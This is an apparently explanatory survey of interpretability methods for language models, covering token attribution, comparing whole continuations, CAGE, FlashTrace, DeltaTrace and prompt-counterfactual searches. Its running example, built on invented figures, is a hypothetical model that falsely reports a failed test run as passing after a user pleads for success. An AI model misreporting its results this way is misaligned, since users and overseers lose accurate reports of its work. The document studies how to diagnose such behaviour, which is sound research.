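CP-LRP is the older version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants. The results are good evidence that both LRP methods find tokens the wrong choice depended on, and do so better than plain gradients. But the new first choice wasn't necessarily right. For example, if the model replaced a forbidden comma with a semicolon, the case would count as fixed even if the itinerary went on to use commas. The results also lack a comparison with masking random tokens, which would show how fragile these preferences were.

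The test also provides little support for the most common error pattern, in which the model neglects an instruction. Masking the top tokens removes words that pushed the model towards the mistake, but a neglected instruction has a score near zero, so masking it should do almost nothing. To test whether neglect caused the error, we would have to strengthen the instruction.

### Is "too little weight" an explanation?

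Saying that a model gave an instruction too little weight may just restate that the model broke it. In the tonic case, though, the words about brackets had substantial scores, which suggests that the instruction had some effect but not enough to prevent the error. Comparing the small model with a larger one also gives some idea of how much weight would have been enough. Neither result shows why the small model gave the instruction so little weight.

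The score itself may also be wrong. You et al. point out that AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on a local approximation. When attention scores are large but similar, the rule can assign little relevance in the heatmap to an input token whose removal would change the output a lot.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that models neglect instructions. It measured a small Llama model's attention to IFEval's constraints with and without written reasoning. On average, reasoning reduced this attention more when it made the answer worse than when it made the answer better. This is only a correlation, and attention is not the same as influence on the output.

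Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, went further and changed the attention. At each step, their method measures the share of attention that goes to the instructions and raises any share below a target of 10%. If the share is 2%, for example, the method multiplies the instructions' attention weights by 5 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which brings the share to about 9%. The proportion of IFEval prompts in which the model followed every instruction rose from 42% to 53% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5 72B. All seven models they tested improved.

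So more attention to instructions prevents some errors, including in models much larger than those of Tan and colleagues. But nearly half of the prompts still failed, and extra attention might also correct errors that weren't caused by neglecting the instruction. The best test would be to apply the method to the cases already labelled from heatmaps. If the labels are informative, extra attention should correct a larger share of the errors attributed to a neglected instruction than of the others.

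Editing the prompt is another way to check a diagnosis. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. They did not test heatmaps, but a heatmap that highlighted "max" and "min" would have suggested that the names caused the error, and the renaming experiment could have confirmed it.

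## From one token to a whole continuation

Tan and colleagues explained each benchmark error by contrasting one wrong token with one better token, but most of the failures they collected didn't fit that form. Many questions about models concern longer outputs, such as why a model wrote a reassuring paragraph rather than a warning. We can compare the probabilities of two whole continuations much as we compare those of two tokens, but the result is harder to interpret.

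### The log-ratio of two continuations

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it. Let x be the prompt, a(t) the token at position t in continuation A, and a(<t) the tokens before it. Using the same notation for B and taking logarithms,

log( P(A | x) / P(B | x) ) = sum over t of log p(a(t) | x, a(<t)) − sum over t of log p(b(t) | x, b(<t)).

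Suppose A and B first differ at position k. Every term before k is the same for both, so these terms cancel. At k, the two tokens follow identical text and share a softmax denominator, which leaves the ordinary logit difference:

log-ratio = z(a(k)) − z(b(k)) + sum over t > k of log p(a(t) | x, a(<t)) − sum over t > k of log p(b(t) | x, b(<t)).

After k, the prefixes differ, so we can't pair A's tokens with B's. For example, A's fifth token and B's fifth token were never candidates for the same place in the same text. One continuation may also be much longer than the other.

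Suppose a test log shows two failures and a model's summary of it begins "The program". The table compares two ways of finishing the sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Position | Continuation A | Probability | Continuation B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | 0.6 | failed | 0.3 |
| 2 | all | 0.5 | two | 0.9 |
| 3 | tests | 0.8 | tests | 0.9 |
| Whole continuation | | 0.240 | | 0.243 |

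"Passed" leads "failed" by 0.69 logits, or odds of 2 to 1. But the rest of A has a log-probability of −0.92, against −0.21 for the rest of B, so the log-ratio of the two continuations is −0.01. An attribution at the first token would therefore explain a clear preference for A, even though B as a whole is very slightly more probable. The word "tests" is third in both continuations, but it still contributes −0.12 to the log-ratio, only because it was easier to predict after "failed two" than after "passed all".

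The total isn't always the right thing to explain. The model never compared the two complete sentences. Greedy decoding would pick "passed" and then, barring a tie, write A, even though B is more probable as a whole. The 0.6 also covers every continuation that starts with "passed", including "passed every test" and "passed its tests". These alternatives take probability away from A's exact wording without making a false report any less likely, much as "U.S. of A." loses probability to "USA". The first token is therefore the better guide here to why the model reported success, while the total explains the choice between these two exact sentences. To compare everything that means "passed" with everything that means "failed", we would have to sample many continuations.

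With a linear attribution method, a prompt word's score for the log-ratio is the sum of its scores for A's tokens minus the sum of its scores for B's. Scoring every token can be slow. Pramanik and colleagues, for example, extend HETA to longer outputs by adding up its scores for each token, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies the subtraction to whole answer sentences. Diffusion models fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot gave a small diffusion model two-option questions in which a chain of facts in the prompt led to the correct option. The target was the correct answer sentence, and the foil was the same sentence with the wrong option. Both sentences are scored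 against the same partly finished text, so words that appear at the same position in both cancel. In a left-to-right model, only the shared words before the first difference would cancel.

On the 286 questions the model got right, support for the correct option fell mostly on the facts that led to it, well above chance. On the 69 it got wrong, support for its answer fell mostly on the facts it had cited. But where the cited facts differed from the correct chain, the two sets had indistinguishable scores, so the method did not show why the model had followed the wrong facts.

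### Four ways to add up the tokens

We can also weight each token's log-probability before summing. Weights of 1 give the plain sum, and weights of 1 divided by the number of tokens in the continuation give the average. A weight of 1 at the first token where the continuations differ and 0 elsewhere gives the first-token contrast. An analyst can also choose weights by how important each token seems.

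| Rule | A minus B in the example | Effect on long answers | Effect on function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.012 | Penalises them | Predictable ones hardly count; others can count as much as content words |
| Average | −0.004 | Favours them if the extra tokens are predictable | Predictable ones raise the score |
| First difference only | +0.693 | Ignores everything after one token | One of them may be all that the explanation covers |
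| Importance weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, divided by their total | +0.266 | Depends on the weights | Can reduce or remove them |

Summing log-probabilities penalises long answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −2.2 and a 100-token answer has one of −22.3. An "of" with a probability of 0.99 subtracts only 0.01. But if "but" and "however" each have a probability of 0.5, choosing either subtracts 0.7, as much as a content word with the same probability.

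Length affects attributions differently, because a prompt word gets credit only for making tokens more or less likely, not for the length penalty itself. In a longer answer, that credit is summed over more tokens. A word that sets the general topic and adds 0.05 points to each of 100 tokens gets 5 points, more than a word that adds 3 points at the one place where the answers diverge.

Averaging log-probability over tokens removes the length penalty but gives higher scores to answers padded with near-certain tokens. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.3, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 1 and 1. Both answers are equally likely, but the first averages −1.20 and the second −0.40. *LBR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes this problem. Earlier work had called the near-certain tokens "ghost tokens".

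The effect is large enough to change results. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that take two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training, the average always favoured the two-token verb. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that tokens become more predictable as a response goes on. After the 20th token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens, which gives longer responses an advantage.

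Summing token scores and averaging them can both mislead on short texts too. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training data affects models, "himself" took two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns took one, which distorted the summed scores. In another grammar test, the correct sentences were longer, and averaging let a comparison model pass when it shouldn't have.

Comparing two continuations only at the first token where they differ avoids these problems and gives an exact contrast between two tokens, but that difference may be trivial. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers to mathematics problems with lower-ranked tokens. Google's Gemma 4 31B, after training to follow instructions, gave its top-ranked opening token a probability of 0.995 and the 20th-ranked token about 0.0000003, a lead of roughly 15 logits.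 Yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever token came first. Explaining such a lead would show why the model preferred one opening phrase, but very little about why its answer was right or wrong. The first token mattered more in the version without instruction training, where accuracy fell from 70% with the first-ranked token to 55% with the 20th.

A model can also favour one answer at the first token and then give another in its text. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that they often differed in models trained to follow instructions.

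Weighting tokens by importance can keep the explanation focused on the words that matter. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses such weights to train models on pairs of better and worse outputs, and divides by the total weight so that long outputs don't dominate. But in an explanation, choosing the weights gives the analyst another way to get the result she wants. In the table, full weight on the first token, half on the second and none on the third turned a tie into a preference for "passed all tests".

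The sum seems the best default for a fixed pair of continuations, because it is the only one of the four that explains their actual log-ratio. It works best with two continuations of similar length. Reporting the contribution at the first token where they differ separately also helps readers see whether the preference arose there or later.

### The Attribution Contract

"Passed" is part of the output when we explain the whole sentence, but it is also part of the input when the model chooses "all". An attribution method can therefore give it a score, just like a word in the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

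- the score being divided, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what is held fixed
- the output being explained, such as one token or a whole response
- the process that generates the text
- the features that are eligible to receive attribution.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible for a score, the highest scores for "noir" go to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt is eligible, the highest score goes to "black". In the second case, "Le chien est" stays in the model's input, but the method doesn't vary it or score it.

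Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. With every earlier token eligible, the attribution was divided as follows, ignoring signs:

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template, including the token that starts the text | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

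The model's own words received slightly more attribution than the question did. But the model wrote those words in response to the question, so the question didn't necessarily matter less. Reading scores for the next token as if they measured the prompt's influence on the response is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

The fallacy can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose a summary contains a false claim, and most of the attribution for it goes to the preceding words of the summary. A developer might conclude that the source document played no part and change how the model samples text. If the developer held those words fixed and attributed the claim only to parts of the document, they might trace it to a misleading passage.

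We can't correct the mistake just by deleting the scores of the generated tokens. When Nguyen held these tokens fixed and ran the attribution again, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The new ranking's correlation with the old one was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The choice of score mattered about as much. The rankings for a token's logit and its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57. A difference is expected because only the log-probability depends on other tokens' logits.

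The exact percentages are less certain. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and the generated text would probably account for a larger share in longer answers. Integrated gradients scores should also add up to the change in the logit, but on this model they did not. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the selection can change along the path from the baseline to the real input. In a check on 60 questions, the median discrepancy was 47% of the change in the logit, even with 200 steps, and holding the selection fixed reduced it to 17%. The scores were still informative, since they beat random rankings for 91% of the tokens in a deletion test.

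Nguyen also points out that an explanation has to be tested on the thing it explains. If it explains a particular response, the test should remove prompt words and score that same response again, because letting the model write a new one would test something else.

For two continuations, the natural contract is to use the log-ratio as the score, hold both continuations fixed and make only the prompt eligible, because the prompt is the only input they fully share. "Passed" is in the prefix of A but not of B, so it has no score for B to subtract from its score for A.

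### CAGE

Holding the generated text fixed leaves out part of the prompt's influence on a later token. If "French" in the prompt led the model to write "Le chien est", and those words then made "noir" likely, "French" affected "noir" partly through them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method meant to include these indirect effects.

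CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score the influence of every earlier token on each generated token. It replaces negative scores with zero and turns the rest into shares that add up to 1:

share(g, i) = max(score(g, i), 0) / sum over all earlier tokens j of max(score(g, j), 0).

It then adds the influence that reached token g through other generated tokens:

total(g, word) = share(g, word) + sum over earlier generated tokens h of share(g, h) × total(h, word).

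Suppose a prompt has two words and the model generates two tokens, g1 and g2. The first, g1, draws 0.8 of its influence from word 1 and 0.2 from word 2. The second, g2, draws 0.1 from word 1, 0.3 from word 2 and 0.6 from g1. The totals for g2 are then

- word 1: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58
- word 2: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

Word 2 has three times the direct influence of word 1, but word 1 has more influence in total. To explain several output tokens, CAGE adds up their totals.

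Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences rather than tokens and compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up the prompt's direct influence on each output sentence and ignores the text in between.

One test of CAGE used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and checked whether the explanation of the final answer covered all the relevant ones. A relevant sentence counted as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. However, this measure rewards spreading attribution evenly, and passing influence along many paths may tend to do that even if the model didn't use all the sentences equally.

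A deletion test gives better evidence because it measures how removing parts of the prompt affects the response. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the response became less probable. CAGE did best in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets.

CAGE still makes the strong assumption that if g2 depends on g1, everything that influenced g1 should get credit for g2 in the same proportions. But g2 may depend on only one property of g1. In the translation, "Le" is there partly because the prompt asked for French and partly because the French word for dog is masculine. If we ask why the model wrote "noir" rather than the feminine "noire", only the second reason matters, but CAGE would credit both "French" and "dog".

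CAGE also discards negative scores, which is a more basic problem for contrastive explanation. When CAGE is used to explain a preference for a target over a foil, negative scores are the evidence for the foil. Suppose word 1 adds 2 points to the preference for "passed" over "failed" and word 2 subtracts 3. CAGE would give word 1 all the credit and word 2 none, even though word 2 had the larger effect and the two together favoured "failed".

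Running CAGE separately on the two continuations and subtracting the results wouldn't recover this information. For each output token, the totals for the prompt always add up to 1, however strongly the prompt supported that token, so the subtraction would give differences in shares of credit rather than contributions to the log-ratio.

Walker and Ewetz removed negative scores because multiplying them along a chain can make signs alternate and values grow very large. But their results suggest that dividing by the total matters more than removing negative scores. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for Qwen 3 8B on a multi-step question-answering task, where a smaller area is better. The underlying attribution method measures the effect of removing sentences.

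| Version | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.241 |
| CAGE | 0.186 |
| CAGE without dividing by the total | 0.212 |
| CAGE without dividing by the total, negative scores kept | 0.214 |

Nearly all of the loss came from no longer dividing by the total, and keeping the negative scores added only 0.002. On a larger Qwen model, keeping them made little difference to this measure but worsened a related one from 0.205 to 0.254. Each test used only 100 inputs. Walker and Ewetz leave graphs with signed influence to future work.

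### FlashTrace

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, explanations take longer to compute and the self-attribution problem gets worse. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain answers by Qwen3 8B. The written reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as it grew longer, while the proportion of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%. Explaining a 5,000-token response one token at a time with integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours.

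FlashTrace treats a span of text as a single target. An attention head sends the same vector from a prompt token to every later position, and only the weight changes. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first and multiply the vector once, instead of repeating the calculation for every token in the span. For a 5,000-token span, it took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest older method.

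FlashTrace then traces the influence back in stages, or hops. It first divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning. Next, it explains the reasoning, giving more weight to the tokens that received more credit. If the first pass gives 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives the prompt 30% of the reasoning's credit, the prompt ends up with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. Pan and colleagues normally use one extra pass.

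FlashTrace's shortcut loses some accuracy. On multi-step questions, it had a deletion score of 0.128 (lower is better), against 0.116 for tracing every token separately, but it took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2. On mathematics problems, FlashTrace scored 0.348, only slightly better than the next best method's 0.354.

FlashTrace also drops negative scores. It measures how much a token's contribution brings the internal numbers closer to the target's, and sets the score to zero if it moves them further away. Pan and colleagues describe this as a measure of how much information reaches the target, not of direct causal effect. FlashTrace can find a passage the model used, but it can't show whether that passage made the response more or less likely.

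Later methods that trace such paths also keep only positive contributions. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) builds its paths from attention weights, which are never negative. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It has the same restriction, but it adds up every path through the generated text, not just those of one or two steps. In one example, counting every path raised the part of a photograph showing an officer's cap from 164th to 2nd among 176 parts.

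### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs in a different way. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, then divides the measured change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. A token gets a positive score if it supported the response and a negative score if it opposed it.

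Ordinary gradients can't reliably measure the effect of a change as large as masking a word, so DeltaTrace divides the actual change in each operation's output by the change in its input. In the earlier example, where the preference stops rising halfway along the path, this gives a slope of 0.5, the same as the average gradient that integrated gradients uses.

When two numbers that the model multiplies both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.5. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. These add up to the full rise of 1.3.

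This rule shares a weakness with AttnLRP. When the model multiplies three numbers, their scores can depend on the order of multiplication. The scores also depend on how tokens are masked. Liang and colleagues replace all the chosen tokens at once with the end-of-text token, which is an unusual input for the model.

In deletion tests on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that involved retrieving several separate items from a long text. In a small comparison, the two methods took about the same time. Part of DeltaTrace's advantage may come from the signs of its scores, because the test removes opposing tokens last, so they don't slow the fall in the response's probability.

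Liang and colleagues explain one response at a time. But their scores add up to a change in log-probability, so we can run the method on two continuations with the same tokens masked and subtract one set of scores from the other. The differences add up to the change in the log-ratio. The table shows this calculation for the two test reports, using invented scores for the user's remark "I really need this to work" and the line of the log that lists two failures.

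| Part of the prompt | "passed all tests" | "failed two tests" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's remark | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Failure line in the log | −2.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The remark favours the false report, and the failure line favours the true one more strongly. With both masked, the log-ratio would be about 1.7 in favour of "passed all tests", and with both present it is about zero. If we had replaced the −2.0 with zero, the failure line would have seemed to contribute only −1.0 to the contrast.

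Such an explanation still depends on which text counts as the output. Suppose the model reasons that "every test succeeded" and then reports a pass. If the target is only the final report and the reasoning is held fixed, the user's remark may score near zero, because the report follows from the reasoning whatever the user said. Including the reasoning in the target would capture the remark's effect on it. But the scores would still apply only to that chain of reasoning, and the model might have reached the same report through another.

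## Finding a changed prompt that yields a different response

AttnLRP, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace trace influence through a model's internal calculations, so they need access to its weights. Another approach requires only sending prompts and reading responses, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private. The analyst picks a property of the whole response, such as whether it is toxic or contradicts the original response, and searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes that property. Any response that differs in that property can serve as the foil, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between strings like "USA" and "U.S. of A."

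The result is a counterfactual explanation in Yin and Neubig's sense, not an attribution.

### CELL

An early version for open-ended text is CELL, which Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) introduced in *CELL your Model*. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into pieces of one, two or three words.
2. Blank out a piece and have a second language model, T5-large, fill the gap with new text.
3. Send the edited prompt to the model under study and collect its response.
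4. Score the new response against the original one.
5. Stop if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, keep editing.

The user chooses the score. To score contradiction, a classifier estimates the probability that the new response contradicts the original, and CELL subtracts the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. For another score, CELL uses a model trained to judge helpfulness and searches for an edit that makes the response less helpful.

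The simplest search tries editing each piece of the prompt, keeps the best edit, and repeats this with the remaining pieces. It could need 20 + 19 + ... + 1 = 210 responses for a prompt with 20 pieces, and 45,150 for one with 300. CELL therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of responses. It starts from several edited prompts, tries further edits to each, and concentrates on those with the best scores. It also returns to the original prompt for new starting points, in case the first ones were poor.

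Luss and colleagues tested both searches on 500 prompts about moral questions. The table shows how often each search found an edit that made Llama 3.1 8B contradict its original response.

| Words per piece | Simple search | CELL | Size of CELL's edits, relative to prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 58% | 19% |
| 2 | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 54% | 68% | 32% |

When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to edit the prompt, its edits led to a contradiction 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL in the same test. But Llama had only one attempt per prompt, while CELL could try many edits and keep the best.

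In one example, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B about the worst part of its job. When CELL changes "worst" to "most important", the model gives an informative answer. Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails, which make a model avoid certain answers. This may be right, but the new prompt is also a different question, which a person would answer differently too.

### Why one changed response is weak evidence

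CELL generates one response for each edited prompt. This is a problem if the model samples its output, because the response might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

An edit to a prompt can seem to change the response when the difference is due to chance, and this becomes more likely as an analyst tries more edits. Suppose a model summarises a failed test run and falsely reports a pass in 60% of its responses, whether or not the user writes "I really need this to work". An analyst sees a false report, deletes the remark and samples one new response. That response has a 40% chance of being truthful, which would make the remark look like the cause of the false report. If she tries five edits that don't affect the rate of false reports, sampling one response for each, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%.

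She should instead compare how often the false report appears with each prompt:

effect = rate with the edited prompt − rate with the original prompt.

If she samples n responses to each prompt and the two rates are p and q, the standard error of the effect is

√( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ).

Suppose the false report appears in 6 of 10 responses to the original prompt and 3 of 10 responses to the edited one. The rate fell by 30 points, but the standard error is 21 points, so the drop could easily be chance. If the counts were 60 of 100 and 30 of 100, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the evidence would be strong. If she found the edit through a search, she should also sample new responses to it, because a search tends to select edits whose first results were good by luck.

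Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but then the experiment explains only the greedy response. If two tokens are almost equally likely early in the response, a trivial edit to the prompt can change everything after them.

The need for rates also follows from what a counterfactual means for a model that samples. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the question of what the model would have written with another prompt has many possible answers, each with a probability. This probability is simply

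P(response | edited prompt),

so we can estimate it by running the edited prompt many times. The original response doesn't appear in the formula. Some researchers instead reuse the random draws behind the original response, which keeps the new response closer to it. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, but argues that it makes counterfactual explanations needlessly hard to find, since they depend on responses that differ a lot from the original.

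More recent work measures rates. Karvonen and colleagues investigate unexpected behaviour by editing prompts, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies their method, sampling ten responses per prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether an edit changed the distribution of responses, and reports the size of the shift and a p-value. The test needs no classifier for a particular property, but a significant result doesn't by itself show which property changed.

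### Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, build repeated sampling into the search. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2 and scored the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average score above zero, although GPT-2 still wrote some negative stories. The explanation is therefore that the average sentiment would have been positive without "horrible".

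In this method, an explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the chosen score below a threshold, when removing only part of the set would not. The algorithm first measures the original prompt's score over many responses. It then replaces one word or sentence at a time with underscores and measures the score again. Any single word or sentence whose replacement brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining items, stopping after it finds five explanations or after 60 seconds.

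The user decides what to average and where to set the threshold. The mean may be enough for sentiment, but the share of toxic responses is more useful for toxicity, since even a few can be a problem. Goethals and colleagues tried three such properties on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller open model.

**Political leaning.** Llama and OLMo continued news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. Each model wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs for "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Masking "RFK" with underscores reduced this to 3 of 10 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 of 10, and masking "to" reduced it to 1 of 10. Since "to" has no obvious connection to politics, part of the effect may come from putting underscores in a headline.

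A follow-up on new headlines gives better evidence. Goethals and colleagues listed the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in headlines. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for 100 new headlines rich in these words, and 38.3% for 100 random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", lowered the 49.8% to 31.4%. But they did not test synonyms for other words in this follow-up, so we don't know how much of the drop came from rewording in general.

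Toxic output was rare, so the threshold was 5 toxic responses out of 100 sampled per prompt. OLMo gave toxic responses to one prompt about Steve Bannon and the Confederate flag in 6 of 100 runs. Masking "call" or "Confederate" reduced this to 0, and masking "Breitbart", "flag" or "high" reduced it to 1.

A score this close to the threshold can easily fall below it by chance. If the true rate were 6% and masking had no effect, each masked prompt would have a 28% chance of scoring below 5. The prompt has 17 words, so about five of them would look like explanations even though masking did nothing. Scores of 0 or 1 would be much less common, which suggests that some of the effect is real. But Goethals and colleagues chose prompts that had produced the most toxic output, so this prompt's true rate may be below 6%.

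In the sentiment experiment, the models continued long story prompts, and the algorithm masked whole sentences. One prompt argued about rights by comparing them to dog ownership. Llama's continuations had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.96, which fell to 0.00 when the algorithm masked two sentences calling certain acts "immoral".

In a follow-up across many prompts, Goethals and colleagues paraphrased the sentences that the explanations had identified, and OLMo's average score fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences instead lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on using the explanations to choose sentences. However, the random choice included a sentence from the explanation about a third of the time, which would have narrowed the gap between the two results.

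The method can't explain behaviour that a model shows regardless of the prompt. If a model's articles lean right for every headline, no edit will bring the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues point out that this failure suggests the cause lies in the model rather than the wording.

### Explaining a reward model's choice

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict what people would prefer. Asking why it scored one response above another is already a contrastive question. Under the usual training method, the difference between the two rewards works like a logit difference:

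odds of preferring A to B = exp( reward(A) − reward(B) ).

A reward model scores a fixed response without sampling, so one comparison per edit is enough.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) edits the responses and keeps the prompt fixed. It uses 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected response better. The reward model then compares the edited response with the other, unedited response. An edit that flips the model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

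On a dataset about harmful requests, this method found edits to each of the two responses that flipped the preference in 69% of comparisons. Asking GPT-4o for 15 edits without naming attributes produced such edits in 22%.

Counting the flips for each attribute over many comparisons indicates which attributes the reward model responds to. Jiang and colleagues studied three small reward models and found that one was particularly sensitive to changes in harmlessness. That model was also the only one trained on the harmful-requests dataset, which is some evidence that the method works.

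The edits also revealed preferences that the original comparison did not show. Given a question about betting on dog fights, this model correctly preferred a response that avoided answering. But making that response disrespectful or adding false information raised the reward the model gave it. In another case, the same model and an older one both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. The older model's preference flipped when edits made the response less appropriate, relevant or assertive, but the newer model's did not. Two models can therefore make the same choice for different reasons, and a change in wording may reverse the choice of only one.

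Flip rates also depend on how far apart the two responses' rewards were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 1.5 flips the preference if that response led by 1, but not if it led by 2. Reporting the change in reward as well would separate these cases and identify semifactuals in which the edit raised the reward when it was supposed to lower it, as the disrespectful edit did.

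These explanations can show what a reward model would encourage during training. We would also have to test the language model trained with it to find out whether that model learned the same preference and whether the preference explains a particular response.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

It takes less computation to ask the model which change to the prompt would have changed its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this in three steps. The model answers a question, rewrites the question so that its answer would be a given alternative, and then answers the rewritten question.

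In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model's own answer was 26, so neither matched the target.

Across seven models, most edits produced the intended answer, but success rates varied a lot between tasks and were below 10% for most models on mathematics problems. Success also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's incomes, its edits succeeded 67% of the time in a fresh conversation and 99% of the time with the earlier exchange in context. The fresh conversation is the fairer test because the earlier exchange contains the intended answer.

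In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the edits were as small as possible. They used simple tables of facts, such as a house's size and number of bedrooms, and collected the model's prediction for every combination so they could find the smallest change that would work. When not asked for small edits, OpenAI's o3 always changed the prediction, but often by a wide margin. When it had to make a house seem worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Asking for the smallest possible edits lowered the seven models' average success rate on an income task from 97% to 36%.

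*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for larger models. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own verdict 4% of the time and the largest model's edits did so 89% of the time, averaged over three ways of asking. When a model was first asked to name the important words, its edits overlapped more with evidence that people had marked. That can make an explanation look more convincing without making it more faithful, and the edits were not consistently more successful at changing the verdict.

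These results are compatible because changing a verdict is easier than finding a small edit that only just changes it. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's opinion of a review, so a model can suggest that edit even if it predicts its own verdicts poorly. Finding the smaller edit requires a more accurate prediction. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and success on their test. Running the edited prompt is an easy way to check a model's answer.

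### Several edits, side effects and scoring errors

Several different edits can often change the response. In the toxicity study, the algorithm found an average of 5.00 explanations per prompt for Llama, where five was the maximum it could return. These explanations are compatible. If removing either of two words changes the response, the original response depended on having both, and if only removing the two together changes it, either word alone was enough. But an analyst can report only the edit that suits her theory, just as she can with foils. Reporting every edit that worked, and how many she tried, would make this harder.

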